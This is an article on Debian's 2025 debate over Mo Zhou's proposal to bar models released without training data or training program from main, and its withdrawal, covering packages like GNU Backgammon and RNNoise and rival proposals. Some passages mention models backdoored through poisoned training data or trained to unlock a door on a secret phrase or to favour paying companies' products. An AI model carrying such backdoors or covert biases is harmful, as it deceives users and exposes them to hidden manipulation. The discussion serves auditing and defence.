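# The 2025 Debian debate over Mo Zhou's proposal on AI models, and its withdrawal

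## What Mo Zhou proposed, and how the text came about (to 21 April 2025)

In April 2025 Mo Zhou, a developer of the Debian operating system who works on its machine-learning packages, asked the project to vote on how to treat AI models whose makers release them under a free software licence but withhold the data or the program that produced them. Companies and laboratories often release models this way. Zhou proposed that Debian not count such models as free software and therefore keep them out of the main section of its archive. Eight developers formally backed the text. Others disputed its practical consequences, its treatment of training data as a model's "source" and its timing, and Zhou withdrew it on 8 May, before any vote.

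### Debian's rules

Debian is an association of volunteers who make a free operating system. Its members, the Debian Developers, mostly look after packages, each of which bundles a piece of software with what a computer needs to install it. To count as free, software must meet the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG), which are printed with Debian's Social Contract. The second guideline requires a program to include its source code. Source code is the text that a programmer writes, which a compiler turns into the binary file that a computer runs. Anyone who has the source can study the program, alter it and build it again, which is mostly impossible with only the binary.

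The guidelines also determine where a package goes. According to Debian's *License information* page, free software belongs in main, and software that fails the guidelines but that Debian may still distribute belongs in non-free. Non-free code that runs inside devices goes in a separate section, non-free-firmware. Packages in contrib must comply with the DFSG, according to Debian's policy manual, but they need software from outside the distribution to build or work. Debian hosts contrib and non-free, but under the Social Contract neither is part of the Debian system. Users can therefore still get a model from non-free, but a program that depends on it cannot be in main.

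The ftpmasters, the team that decided which packages entered the archive, ordinarily applied the guidelines to each new package. The developers can also decide a question collectively, by a general resolution (GR). Under Debian's constitution (2022), any developer may propose one, but other developers must sponsor it. The number of sponsors required is half the square root of the total membership or five, whichever is smaller, so a project with a hundred or more members needs five. Once the sponsors have signed, developers discuss the proposal for two to three weeks, during which others can add rival options to the ballot if they find their own sponsors. Voters then rank the options, one of which is always "None of the above".

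### How a model is made

Like a compiled program, an AI model is a file that a computer produces from something else, in this case training data and a training program. The makers first gather the data, such as labelled photographs, recordings with transcripts, or an enormous amount of text. They write a training program, which sets up a network of numbers and runs the data through it repeatedly. Each time, the program compares the network's output with the output expected from the data and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Training a small model may take minutes on a laptop, while training a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, takes weeks on a great many specialised processors.

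The numbers left at the end are the model's weights. Zhou described the file that holds them as essentially "a collection of matrices and vectors" in the proposal, which Timo Röhling (2025) quoted in full when sponsoring it. An ordinary program, the inference program, loads this file and uses the weights to calculate an answer.

A person who receives only the weights can run the model and train it further on new data (fine-tuning), but cannot inspect the original training data or repeat the training with part of that data removed. Zhou's case depends on treating the data and the training program as the source and the weights as the binary.

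### From "toxic candy" to a ballot option

Zhou had held this view for years. A discussion on Debian's development list in 2018 ended without a conclusion, and in May 2019 Zhou offered a first draft of a policy in *Bits from /me* (Zhou, 2019). The draft was prompted by nltk_data, a package of datasets and models. Without it, two popular Python toolkits for processing language lose most of their functions. Zhou sorted models into three classes: Free, "ToxicCandy" and Non-free. A ToxicCandy model has an open source licence, but its makers hide the training data.

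The draft grew into the machine-learning policy of Debian's Deep Learning Team. Gard (2021), in *Clarification regarding "complete training program" in ML policy draft*, quoted a passage from it that set three conditions for a Free Model. The model had to have a free licence; the data or simulator used to train it had to be freely licensed and open to anonymous users; and the training program had to be "present and complete". Gard asked about a program published in full more than five years earlier that depended on software no longer easy to run. In Gard's own case, some repair work was enough. The 2025 proposal does not resolve harder cases, because its only test is whether the makers provide the original program.

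The policy never had official standing. A disclaimer at its head calls the draft "UNOFFICIAL", as danpb (2024) pointed out in *Debian policy*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN. Its vocabulary also annoyed people. One reader, quoted in a reply in the same discussion (2019), feared that a name like "ToxicCandy" would keep developers from deciding rationally. Six years later, Holger (2025), in *language*, supported a request that people stop using words like "toxic" in technical discussion. By then Zhou had replaced the label with a long descriptive phrase in the text for the vote.

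A dispute outside Debian turned the old policy into a proposed vote. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition, was about to publish a definition of open source AI. The draft then open for comment required "data information", a description of the training data, but not the data itself. In *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024), Zhou argued that this would protect monopolies behind a "dataset barrier", and gave the example of a model that starts to deliver advertisements. With ordinary open source software, a user can find the code that shows the advertisement, delete it and recompile the program. With a model whose data is secret, Zhou wrote, only the original maker could diagnose the fault and produce a clean version. This claim is central to the argument but is also its weak point, because fine-tuning can change a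 model's behaviour without the original data. Sam Hartman, another developer, made this objection in *A Different Take on AI* (2025) and announced a competing option based on it.

Christian Kastner (2024), later one of the sponsors, agreed with Zhou's criticism of the definition and remarked in passing that the matter would be worth a GR. In reply, Zhou promised to prepare a draft. Zhou also had a reason that concerned only Debian. Without a common position, the ftpmasters would have to interpret "those binary blobs case-by-case".

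Then nothing happened for three months. On 25 January 2025 Sean Whitton (2025) asked whether Zhou had looked at the matter again, and Zhou replied with a wry remark about what happens when there is no deadline. Later that day Zhou announced a simpler subject for the vote, which was how Debian interprets the DFSG for AI models and software. Stefano Zacchiroli (2025), a computer scientist and co-founder of the software archive Software Heritage, welcomed the plan, partly because many people took the unofficial policy for Debian's position. Zacchiroli also suggested asking the ftpmasters if they already had an answer. At the end of the month a developer asked about the "planned" resolution, and Zhou said that no draft existed yet and asked not to be pushed. Debian was close to the freeze before its next release, when changes to packages largely stop, and important packages still needed work.

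Zhou nevertheless sent a draft to the debian-ai and debian-project lists two days later, on 2 February, and asked for views on three questions: whether the options were clear to people who did not know how AI is made, what action would follow from the vote, and whether a proposal had to be neutral, given that its author clearly favoured one side. Zhou had not yet consulted the ftpmasters.

This February text was closer to a complete ballot than to a single proposal, with a Proposal A, a Proposal B and a Proposal C. Proposal B stated the opposing view. Dávila Quintero (2025), replying on the list, described it as "'Toxic Candy' is free software" and thought that voting for it would mean siding against creators in the copyright cases then before the courts. Holger advised Zhou to separate the options from the background. Holger also said that Proposal C was superfluous, because every ballot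 already lets voters ask for further discussion, and that Zhou had no duty to be neutral when anyone else could propose an alternative.

Zacchiroli agreed, and thought the text far too long for a vote, since the more explanation a resolution contains, the more likely somebody is to dislike part of it and vote no for a side reason. (He also asked, in reply to the same draft, how Debian would package and host large training datasets.) Zhou followed the advice, so the April version contains only Proposal A and moves most of the explanation into four appendices. The drawback was that the opposing view would now be on the ballot only if its supporters wrote an option and found five sponsors themselves.

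Zhou posted the proposal to the debian-vote list on 19 April. In the earlier thread, Zhou said that this was a first attempt at a GR, mentioned not having known the rule about five sponsors, and invited people to second the text or "propose something different". Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) page dates the discussion period from 21 April and lists eight sponsors: François Mazen, Timo Röhling, Matthias Urlichs, Christian Kastner, Boyuan Yang, Gunnar Wolf, Carsten Leonhardt and Andrea Pappacoda.

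### What Proposal A covers

Zhou defined the models in question by three conditions:

1. The model has a free licence that meets the DFSG, such as MIT or Apache-2.0.
2. Its makers trained it on data, or in a simulator, that is private, proprietary or inaccessible to the public.
3. Its makers do not provide the original training program.

The proposal covers a model that meets the first condition and at least one of the other two. For example, it covers a speech recogniser under the MIT licence if its makers publish the training program but not the recordings, or the recordings but not the program. People often call such models "open weights". Under Proposal A they "are not seen as DFSG-compliant" and cannot enter main.

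The proposal does not cover models without a free licence, which are already non-free, or cases where the model, the data, the training program and the inference program all have free licences. Zhou saw no need for a vote on either case. The proposal also excludes ordinary software, including the frameworks and inference programs that run models, because the existing rules cover it. Zhou reminded readers that "AI" here includes models for computer vision and audio, not just chatbots.

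Zhou kept the proposal narrow on purpose. During the discussion, Zhou told the list that earlier attempts to cover every case had only exposed more problems, and that this one case would deal with more than 80 per cent of the trouble with little effort. For the same reason Zhou took no position on non-free, and explained the danger of taking one with a story about "Schrodinger's Firmware". In the story, Debian has barred such models from non-free and non-free-firmware as well. In January a chip company releases proprietary firmware that anyone may redistribute, and Debian packages it. In February the company announces that it used machine learning in the firmware, and Debian has to remove the package. By March the developers are worrying about every other opaque file in the section, since a similar announcement could follow for any of them.

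In Appendix D, on Debian's site, Zhou conceded that almost no useful existing model could enter main, and that people might call Debian too conservative. Zhou also saw an awkward difference from the early free software movement, when individual programmers could write a program such as the text editor Emacs and then declare it free. Individuals cannot easily train a large model, so a community may define "free software AI" without being able to make any that is more than educational. In the proposal's favor, Zhou noted that users already routinely download models from the internet, and that Debian's mirrors, the servers around the world that copy its archive, would not have to carry packages of ten gigabytes or more.

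Gunnar Wolf (2025) gave a similar reason for sponsoring the text. Wolf argued that Debian cannot "magically extend DFSG-freeness" to a binary it cannot recreate or modify, and that users who want such a model can get it elsewhere, perhaps from Debian's non-free section. Andrea Pappacoda emphasized power more. Slides for a November 2025 talk, *why you cannot apt install an llm yet*, include the question of whether it is fair that only a model's author should know the data.

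### Must the data be in Debian too?

The sentence that developers would have voted on is less exact than Zhou's definition. It concerns models "without original training data or program", which in everyday English means models that lack both. On that reading, the rule would not cover a model whose makers released the program but withheld the data. Under Zhou's definition, it would cover a model missing either one. But the definition was in the introduction to the 19 April message, and Zhou told the list that only the short text under the heading "Proposal A" was up for a vote. Debian's vote page reproduces that text, including its reference to files "as explained above", but no explanation appears above it.

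Ian Jackson, a developer who supported the proposal's intent, noticed the problem and a larger one. Jackson took the phrase to mean that a free model needs both its data and its training software, and that both must be in main, not just available somewhere outside Debian, possibly under a non-free licence. Jackson admitted that others could read the wording differently, but said it should be clear to the members and to the ftpmasters, who would have to apply it.

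In a comment on LWN's April article about the debate, *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, geofft (2025) expressed surprise at Jackson's reading, mainly because some datasets are so large. Zhou's definition does not require Debian to host the data. A dataset on a public server under a free licence is neither inaccessible nor proprietary. Jackson's rule is therefore much stricter than Zhou's wording, although it follows Debian's usual practice of keeping a program's source in the archive with the program.

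Geofft then asked about data that anyone can read but that has no free licence. Public code repositories contain a lot of code with no licence, or with one that forbids commercial use. Makers of language models also argue that training on copyrighted prose is fair use, but this defence in American law, even if it succeeds, gives Debian no right to redistribute the prose. All these models fail if the data must be in main, but some might pass if it need only be open to the public. The outcome then depends largely on whether "proprietary" in Zhou's second condition covers every copyrighted web page or only data that a company sells or guards.

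A parallel difficulty concerned the training program. Many such programs need CUDA, the proprietary software through which programs compute on Nvidia's graphics chips. Debian carries CUDA in non-free, so a program that depends on it can go no higher than contrib. Geofft asked what follows when a model needs CUDA for its training but not for its use. The cases come out as follows:

| Licence of the model | Training data | Training program | Result under Proposal A |
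|---|---|---|---|
| Not free | Any | Any | Non-free already, no vote needed |
| Free | Private, proprietary or inaccessible | Any | Not in main |
| Free | Any | Not provided | Not in main |
| Free | Free licence | Free licence | Free; on Jackson's reading, only if both are in main |
| Free | Public, but no free licence | Free licence | Unclear; not in main on Jackson's reading |
| Free | Free licence | Free licence, but needs CUDA | Unclear; not in main on Jackson's reading |

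As geofft pointed out, anyone making a serious language model meant to be freer than existing ones would run into these situations almost at once, and geofft urged Zhou to clarify the intention before a vote.

Zhou did reply on LWN, under the name lumin, but only on a smaller point. Geofft had wondered why the text said "open source" when Debian's own documents use the term "free software". Zhou had noticed this while writing, but the alternative was to declare that models under a "DFSG-compliant" licence are not DFSG-compliant, which looked to Zhou like a paradox. Other commenters disagreed. If a company ships a program under the GPL, which obliges distributors to provide source code, but withholds the source, the program is unfree even though its licence is free. Geofft suggested calling the licence "DFSG-compatible" and keeping "compliant" for the software as a whole.

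On 5 May Hartman raised the same complaint on the Debian list, arguing that Debian should care whether a licence meets its own guidelines, not whether the Open Source Initiative has approved it. Zhou (2025) adopted the wording "DFSG-compatible license" that day in *Proposal A Amendament*. Under the constitution an amendment stands unless one of the option's sponsors objects within 24 hours, and Wolf wrote to confirm support for the new wording. The change did not address the questions about public data and CUDA.

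## Which packages would be affected, and whether Debian could retrain the models

If training data is a model's source, Debian has to store the data somewhere and decide whether to use it. Zacchiroli (2025) raised this in February in *when will we rebuild AI-based software from sources/datasets?*, a reply to Zhou's draft. He favoured the strict option at the time and said he was not arguing against it. He wanted a rough idea of how Debian would implement it, because developers had considered how to implement several earlier resolutions only after voting on them.

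### Storing the data and repeating the training

Zacchiroli imagined an image classifier that a photo manager such as digiKam might one day include. The model would take up about 1 GiB and its training data about 10 GiB, though he thought the second figure was probably too low. He suspected that most developers would not ship the data with their program. Debian's packagers would then have to add the data to the program's source package, make a separate source package for it, set up special hosting, or link to a site that Debian does not control.

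Linking to training data is the easiest option, but Debian does not accept a link in place of ordinary source code. Russ Allbery, a developer who had maintained the GNU Backgammon package for years, pointed this out in April in the thread about the proposal (Allbery, 2025, *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*). Debian had never applied this rule to training data, and Allbery was unsure whether that was right.

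Zacchiroli found it hardest to say when Debian should retrain a model. If it never did, it would distribute models without checking that the supposedly free data and training program produce them. This reminded him of the attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. In 2024 a trusted co-maintainer turned out to have hidden a backdoor in its release files, where ordinary review of the source code had missed it. Zacchiroli did not think Debian should rule out retraining a model when retraining was feasible.

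Debian could also retrain the models at every package build. It might need to buy a dozen graphics processors for its build machines and schedule these jobs separately. The training data would probably go into separate source packages, and the program would depend on the models built from them. Zacchiroli liked this arrangement, despite the expense. As a compromise, Debian could retrain occasionally, perhaps once per release, much as motivated developers sometimes rebuild a compiler from scratch. Each package would then need a standard command that regenerates the weights.

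Retraining would still not let users check models the way they can check many ordinary programs. Many Debian packages build reproducibly, which means that anyone can compile the source and get the same file, byte for byte. Training is mostly not reproducible in this way, as Zacchiroli noted. If Debian shipped weights it had trained, users would no longer have to trust the original maker's file, but they could not confirm Debian's file by repeating the training.

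Matthias Urlichs, one of the proposal's sponsors, was more pessimistic. Urlichs (2025) wrote in the same thread that Debian's build machines could not reproduce the networks at all, so Debian would mostly have to trust the publisher. Urlichs saw little danger in this for a backgammon engine or for software that reads scanned text, since a person would check anything important. A language model that controls a house would be more dangerous, because its maker could have trained it to unlock the back door on hearing a secret phrase.

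### Which packages in main would break the rule?

Zacchiroli's classifier was hypothetical, but main already contained models. Soon after Zhou posted the proposal, Simon McVittie asked how many of those models matched the proposal's definition (McVittie, 2025, in the April thread). When developers change Debian's packaging policy, they normally estimate how many packages will immediately have a bug serious enough to keep them out of a release. McVittie thought a vote that changed what counts as free software should also come with such an estimate, especially because Debian was preparing a release.

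The replies gave examples of packages that might be affected but no total. Ansgar (2025) expected Debian to lose Tesseract, which reads text in scanned images, and OpenCV, which recognises objects in pictures, and possibly the speech synthesisers Festival and Flite. Helmut Grohne (2025) added board games, and warned that accessibility features might stop working for anyone who had not enabled non-free. Urlichs doubted that Debian would have to remove the programs, and suggested moving them to contrib and their model files to non-free.

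Grohne would have preferred a separate section for models, like the one for firmware. Weights influence a calculation but typically cannot make a computer run arbitrary instructions, so a malicious model can do less damage than a malicious program. But once a program acts on a model's output, a bad output can be enough to cause damage, as Urlichs's example of the house shows.

It was unclear whether Tesseract belonged on Ansgar's list. In February, Smedegaard had described conflicting evidence about it in *when will we rebuild AI-based software from sources/datasets?* (2025). A Debian bug report was optimistic about its training data, but a comment from the project gave the data as "all the WWW", and others mentioned non-free fonts. Paul Wise, a Debian developer who comments on LWN as pabs, said from memory that things had improved enough for Tesseract to meet even the stricter requirements,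 but gave no details (pabs, 2025, *Tesseract*).

Developers also disagreed about what counts as a model. Ansgar asked about other tables of numbers with uncertain origins, such as the S-boxes that encryption algorithms use to scramble data, or preset tuning values in drivers. Osamu (2025), who generally liked the proposal, had worried about software for typing Japanese. Zhou's old machine-learning policy had a "ToxicCandy Allowlist" that classed this software as not AI, but Proposal A did not mention the list. Osamu thought people would more readily vote yes if Debian could justify adding Ansgar's examples to it. That might work for S-boxes, but it is harder to justify for OpenCV, since Zhou had said that "AI" includes computer vision.

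### GNU Backgammon

The developers closely examined one package, GNU Backgammon (gnubg), a game whose computer player uses a small neural network. It has been in Debian since 2001. Allbery had packaged it without the training data, treating the weights as source code, and Pappacoda later said that for more than twenty years nobody cared where the weights came from.

Allbery named gnubg in reply to McVittie, but said this was not an objection to the proposal. Allbery wrote that gnubg's weights had no source "under this definition", and that a source might not exist anywhere, because the developers had done much of the training by hand.

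Zacchiroli had already looked into retraining the gnubg network, which is smaller than 1 MiB in Debian. About 80 MiB of training data is online with no stated licence, and the training program is available under the GPL. He found these only after asking on the gnubg mailing list, and received some of the links by private email. He downloaded everything but could not rerun the training. The first obstacle was that the program is written in Python 2, an obsolete version of the language. He therefore described the data and program as only "allegedly" available.

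Under Zhou's definition, gnubg probably stays in main, because its data is on a public server and its training program is also public. The definition does not require the program to run on a modern computer, or anyone to have checked that it produces gnubg's weights. It is unclear whether the data counts as "proprietary". Under copyright law, the author of a work without a licence normally keeps all rights to it. But Allbery and Zacchiroli thought that records of backgammon games were probably facts, which copyright does not protect. Urlichs added that a collection of such records might still be legally protected as a database.

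Under Ian Jackson's stricter reading, gnubg currently fails because its data is not in main. Adding the 80 MiB of data would be easy, but Debian would first have to accept unlicensed data as free. If Debian wanted to rebuild the network with the old program, someone would also have to get that program working. Zacchiroli's gut feeling was that gnubg could stay in main if somebody put in significant work and reproduced the training at least once. He still wanted a broader analysis of the proposal's effects, as McVittie had asked.

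So the same package could comply or not depending on how a developer interpreted the sentence. Finding out that there was a training program to judge had also taken a computer scientist some investigation, and a survey of the archive would have to repeat that work for each model.

### RNNoise and Opus

RNNoise, a small neural network that removes background noise from speech, is a case where the developers published a model's missing parts. In *RNNoise's model and DFSG* (2021), someone asked whether the model could enter main, given that it was "not completely open". The message linked to a search of Debian's source code for a string of numbers from the weights, which found them in packages already in the archive.

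The developers later retrained RNNoise. According to their release note for *RNNoise version 0.2*, the models they distribute are now trained only on publicly available datasets. Public data need not have a free licence, but Wise reported in 2024 that the training code and data could all be downloaded under free licences (Wise, *Debian & libre machine learning models?*). Wise also wrote that free firmware takes more work to package than proprietary firmware, because Debian has to package the tools and build it from source, and that free models would probably be harder to integrate for similar reasons.

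RNNoise therefore passes Zhou's test, while Jackson's would also require its data to be in main. The data was not in main when Debian finally accepted a separate RNNoise package in July 2026. The copyright file in Debian's *rnnoise 0.2+ds-1* (2026) lists ready-made weights and the training scripts, but no datasets. RNNoise's build script downloads the model, but Debian's build machines work offline, so the packager put the finished weights into the source package. The reviewer accepted this without comment, and the package reached Debian's testing distribution five days after it entered the archive. In Zacchiroli's terms, Debian could perhaps retrain this model but ships it without doing so.

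The audio format Opus raised the same problem on a larger scale. In March 2024 its Debian maintainer, IOhannes, wrote in *ML-policy in action?* about a new version that included a trained model. The Opus developers had published the training code and links to freely licensed datasets, which IOhannes estimated at 80 GB compressed. But the release itself contained only the finished weights, and the developers had said vaguely that the data "might need manual assembling". Zhou's unofficial policy described standard commands for fetching data and reproducing a model. IOhannes looked for a package to copy, but a search of Debian's source code found none that used those commands.

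### The practical problems

After reading Zacchiroli's findings about gnubg, Allbery set out four practical problems. Allbery sympathised with the strict position and found it simpler than the alternatives, but worried that developers might adopt it without realising that it ruled out nearly all machine learning.

The data is often huge, and hardly anyone wants it except to confirm that the model is free. Allbery had often patched gnubg's ordinary code but had never considered changing its training data. According to Pappacoda's talk, the largest Debian package is about 1 GB, while the original dataset for GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by today's standards, was 40 GB. Allbery returned to the size of the data in May, calling it the strongest argument against requiring the data but not a good enough excuse to give up on providing source.

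Training can also take more computing power than Debian would want to use. But unless Debian trains the model, it cannot be sure it has the right data. The same difficulty reminded Zacchiroli of XZ.

Even a successful training run may not settle the matter, because training usually involves some randomness and will not easily reproduce the original weights. Allbery suspected that many developers would not have bothered to design a reproducible process even where one was possible.

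Finally, the data may be lost or hard to find. Some developers would start from scratch if they ever retrained a model, so they have no reason to keep the old data. Debian has long asked developers for missing source code, but Allbery noted that most packagers strongly dislike doing so.

Zacchiroli added a fifth problem, material with no licence. The ftpmasters normally judge licences, so once they accept the MIT licence, they can accept it for every program that uses it. For datasets without a licence, they would have to decide case by case whether copyright applies. Allbery gave the example of chess. The moves of a game are facts, but a commentator's notes on them can be copyrighted, and Allbery did not know whether marks such as "!" and "??" beside the moves could be too.

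These problems are most severe for large language models. Allbery would not have minded losing those, but feared that developers had only them in mind and would also throw out older, more useful kinds of machine learning. Pappacoda, who did sponsor the proposal, similarly said that Debian cannot currently retrain large language models, but that not all models are language models.

Charles Plessy (2025), in *General Resolution: Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, thought that people were overstating the resources needed. For the models then in Debian, Plessy found it hard to believe that the free software community could not solve the hosting problem if it really cared. Plessy also wanted to compare the environmental footprint of retraining with that of an entire Debian release, including the mass rebuilds, automated tests, worldwide mirrors and a couple of annual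 conferences. Retraining every model in the archive once or a few times might look modest by comparison.

Plessy gave no figures. The gnubg case supports the argument, because its data would fit easily in a source package. The argument is weaker for Opus, whose 80 GB of data is about eighty times the size of Debian's largest package. More disk space or faster processors also would not recover data that a developer had thrown away, or supply a licence for it.

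### What maintainers would do instead

In May, Clint Adams described a hypothetical case, which Josefsson (2025) quoted in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data*. Suppose Debian has a program that lets a disabled person move the mouse pointer by looking around. Its face-tracking models were trained on 75 GB of images from Disney films, which the models' makers keep private for fear of a lawsuit. Debian could remove the program, change it to download the models from a website that might disappear, or assemble 75 GB of free, labelled images itself, but Adams thought none of these options was good.

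Zacchiroli thought Proposal A was quite likely to win. If it did, maintainers would have to either patch programs to download their models on first use or give up the packages, and he expected them to choose the download. Zhou had already accepted that Debian would rely on downloads, and did not think this would be a problem for users. Allbery likewise saw no need for Debian to host non-free data that people could get elsewhere.

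Zacchiroli disagreed, arguing that users would end up with the same models, probably automatically, so the rule would not protect them. Maintainers would have more work, and users would lose the security and mirrors that come with a Debian package. People who only wanted to fine-tune a model, which they could do without the original data, would no longer find it in the archive.

Urlichs's plan would avoid some of these problems by keeping the model files in non-free, if Debian allowed them there. But a program that needs a package from non-free has to move to contrib, while one that downloads the same file might be able to stay in main. Maintainers would then have a reason to choose downloading, which is less safe. Zacchiroli asked whether Debian would also bar programs that download their models from main, which Proposal A left open.

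## Whether training data is the source of a model, and the rival proposals

Debian would have little reason to store training data if the data were not a model's source. Aigars Mahinovs, a Debian developer and software engineer at BMW, argued in late April that it is not. In a passage that Allbery quoted in reply, Mahinovs said that people who want a language model for a particular company or field start from the finished weights of a general model and fine-tune them. The usual test for source code, which comes from the GPL, is the "preferred form of modification", the form in which one would choose to change a work. Mahinovs said that the weights are the source by that test, and that the original data is needed only to make the model again.

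### Is fine-tuning a modification?

Allbery compared fine-tuning to using a library, which is ready-made code that other programs call. Most people use a library without changing it. Allbery very rarely wants to modify libc, the library on which nearly every program in Debian depends, but Debian would not ship it without source, because people sometimes do need to change it. Mahinovs had added that a developer on a desert island would be better off with a finished model than without one, and Allbery answered that this is true of all proprietary software. Allbery was also suspicious of how convenient the case for treating weights as source was, since treating the data as source is very difficult and anyone would be tempted to find a reason not to.

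Mahinovs gave the example of a programming editor that saves its settings as a binary memory dump. If a maintainer drew on years of experience to choose good default settings through the menus, Mahinovs argued, nobody would demand that experience as the source of the file. Allbery agreed that the dump would be its own source, but only because a person made it directly. An automated process makes a model's weights, and Allbery saw no problem with treating human and computer activity differently.

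Hartman (2025), in *Proposal Alternative*, rejected the library comparison. Hartman thought fine-tuning all of a model's weights was much more like programming in Smalltalk, where programmers can change a running system and then save its whole memory to a file. LoRA, a lighter method, leaves the original weights unchanged and stores a set of adjustments to them, which Hartman likened to patch files. The fourth guideline already accepts patch files as a way to distribute changes. Hartman did not think people would choose to start from the original data even if it were available.

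Some changes to a model would require retraining it from its data. In LWN's *Comments on "Debian debates AI models and the DFSG"* (2025), geofft wrote that current techniques cannot reliably remove a piece of knowledge from a finished model, but that deleting the relevant data and retraining is simple in principle, though expensive. A developer might also want to use the same data with a different training program. Hardware improves too, so a user of an old Debian release might find retraining much easier than it was when the model entered the archive. Another reader, kleptog, thought that the vast majority of people would still do better to fine-tune an existing model.

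These claims are compatible, as Zacchiroli told Mahinovs in mid-May, after the withdrawal. For big models, most modifications will start from the weights, but the most general ones need the full dataset and training program. In another message, Zacchiroli noted that the DFSG refers only to ["source code"]. Debian reads this as the preferred form for modification, so it rejects JavaScript compressed into an unreadable file. But Zacchiroli wrote that models might be the first case in which one file has several sources, each preferred by different users for different changes. Debian would then need more than the preferred-form test to decide which of them to require in main.

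### What if the developers have no data either?

Debian usually avoids arguing about preferences by looking at what a program's own developers (its "upstream") do. In February Hartman said that Debian generally accepts as the preferred form whatever form the people working on a package use to change it.

Allbery had applied this reasoning to GNU Backgammon in the 2018 discussion, calling its weights the preferred form of modification because, as far as Allbery knew, upstream had no special dataset. The game's developers would change the network the same way any user would, by training it further or starting over with a new one. By April 2025, Allbery no longer thought the weights had a source under Zhou's definition.

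The old reasoning persisted, however. When Allbery remarked that some developers would discard their data and start afresh if they ever retrained, Matthew Vernon asked on 28 April what the preferred form could be in such a case. Allbery replied in mid-May, after the withdrawal, and would require the data even if upstream had never kept it, because source should mean more than a theoretically equal footing with upstream. This position is consistent, but it means that some models can become free only if somebody retrains them from new data.

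On 14 May, also after the withdrawal, Soren Stoutner said that training data was one of the preferred forms of modification. Mahinovs challenged this on grounds of cost, asking Stoutner to imagine a language model whose data anyone could download with a script, but which took 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors a month to train, with a few billion dollars of investment and several million dollars of electricity. Mahinovs asked whether the data would still be the preferred form, and whether Stoutner would rather edit the raw data or the script that collects it. Stoutner chose the raw data. Mahinovs found this "frankly very hard to believe" and suspected that Stoutner had picked the answer for its consequences. Allbery had feared that people would choose the opposite answer for much the same reason.

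The point about the script is a good one, since few people would want to edit gigabytes of text by hand. The point about the processors is weaker. It shows that almost nobody could use the data, but a compiled program is not source code, even if compiling it is extremely expensive.

### Auditing and tampering

People also read source code to find out what a program does. Replying to Hartman on 5 May, Bill Allombert objected that nobody can know what is inside a model without the original data, and that the model might produce backdoors or copyrighted material.

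Allbery expanded on this in the mid-May message, arguing that source should let people audit software and see how its makers built it, and that weights allow neither. For example, weights do not show how the makers chose to label the data. Allbery cited research in which controlling a small part of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor that determines a language model's responses to certain prompts. Companies also have a financial motive to tamper. A company could give away a model trained to describe the company's products, or those of anyone who pays, favourably.

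Allbery argued that the data would make it possible to search for such tampering, probably with automated tools, though he did not claim it would be easy to find. Someone who found it could then retrain at least the smaller models without the offending material. With only the weights, the search would require reverse engineering, which is far harder.

This is a better argument for requiring data than the one about modification, because a person can fine-tune a model without learning what is wrong with it. But meeting Proposal A's requirements would not fully address the concern, since a dishonest company could publish clean data alongside doctored weights, and Debian often could not retrain the model to check.

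### Glaser's text

Thorsten Glaser, who posts on LWN as mirabilos, wanted stricter rules than Zhou. Glaser (2025), in *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, signed a first version on 23 April. Asked how it differed from Zhou's, Glaser answered that it took "a hard anti-AI stance", with some exceptions, and set rules for all models and for every section of the archive. He revised it on 8 May and again on 9 May, the day after Zhou's withdrawal. The last version, *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models (v3)* (2025), has five clauses:

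1. Even for non-free, the makers must have obtained and used all the training material lawfully and honoured its licences, and the package must reproduce the copyright notices of everything that went into the training. The clause also classes the output of generative AI as derived from the training data and the prompt.
2. A model in contrib may need something from outside main in order to run, such as a driver, but must otherwise meet the conditions for main.
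3. For main, all the training material must be available, open to audit and under a free licence, and all the training software must itself be in main.
4. Debian must either train the model whenever it builds the package, or be able to train it separately and get the same result. The two results need not match byte for byte if experts find no functional difference.
5. Very large packages go through Debian's normal procedures, such as asking the relevant teams first.

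The fourth clause deals with the worry about clean data and doctored weights, which Zhou's proposal leaves unresolved. It is probably the hardest clause to satisfy, since most training is not reproducible and Glaser did not say how experts should compare two sets of weights. Models trained with CUDA would fail the third clause, because CUDA is not in main.

The revisions mostly softened the text. Glaser dropped a ban on models in non-free-firmware, since Debian probably cannot tell whether a firmware file contains one. He also specified that bugs resulting from the proposal could not delay trixie, the release then in preparation, and gave models already in the previous release, bookworm, four extra years. Josefsson, who had suggested bookworm as the cut-off instead of January 2020, backed the text.

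On LWN, geofft wrote that if Ian Jackson was right that Zhou's rules required the training data to be in main, they differed little in practice from Glaser's. Geofft even thought Glaser's rules were more lenient, because they might allow a free model trained on non-free data into contrib. Glaser replied on 27 April that he had meant such a model to go only in non-free.

### Hartman's text

Hartman's option, posted on 5 May, would admit a model to main if Debian's users could modify it in practice. The package would have to contain a preferred form of modification. According to Hartman, this could be the original training data, or a base model together with the data used to fine-tune it, especially if users can swap in a different base model. In some cases it could also be a model with tools for further training, provided that upstream makes its own changes that way.

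Under the option's last sentence, nothing counts as the preferred form if upstream keeps a better one private. This prevents a company from withholding its data and retraining from it while telling everyone else to rely on fine-tuning.

Compliance then depends largely on who upstream is. If volunteers fine-tune a company's open-weights model for use in their own program, they can comply by publishing everything they have, since they never had the company's data. Hartman explicitly wanted to permit this and described it as liberating software. If Debian distributed the company's model as a standalone package, the company would be upstream, and its private data might disqualify the same weights.

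### Mahinovs's text and the Open Source Initiative

Mahinovs first suggested that Debian endorse the Open Source AI Definition, which the Open Source Initiative had published in 2024. As Mahinovs summarised it, the definition accepts "data information" in place of data that nobody may redistribute. This information must describe how the model's makers acquired and processed the data, in enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce the data and then the model.

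Hartman preferred this to Proposal A but would have ranked it below leaving the matter undecided. The definition relies on the four freedoms, which have no formal role in the DFSG, and judges licences by the Open Source Initiative's criteria instead of Debian's. Hartman also doubted that a description of the data would guarantee that anyone could modify the model. According to another participant, some critics of the definition had set up rival definitions to insist that weights without training data are not open source.

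Mahinovs (2025) then wrote a separate option, *Draft: Proposal Alternative*, signed on 6 May. It declares that a model's source is the "training data information", not the training data itself, which it treats as an intermediate product, like the temporary files a compiler leaves behind. A model complies only if its makers provide the training data information in full. If retraining is impractical or prohibitively expensive, they must also provide a way to modify the finished model. This requirement deals with Hartman's last objection, and Hartman seconded the text on 7 May.

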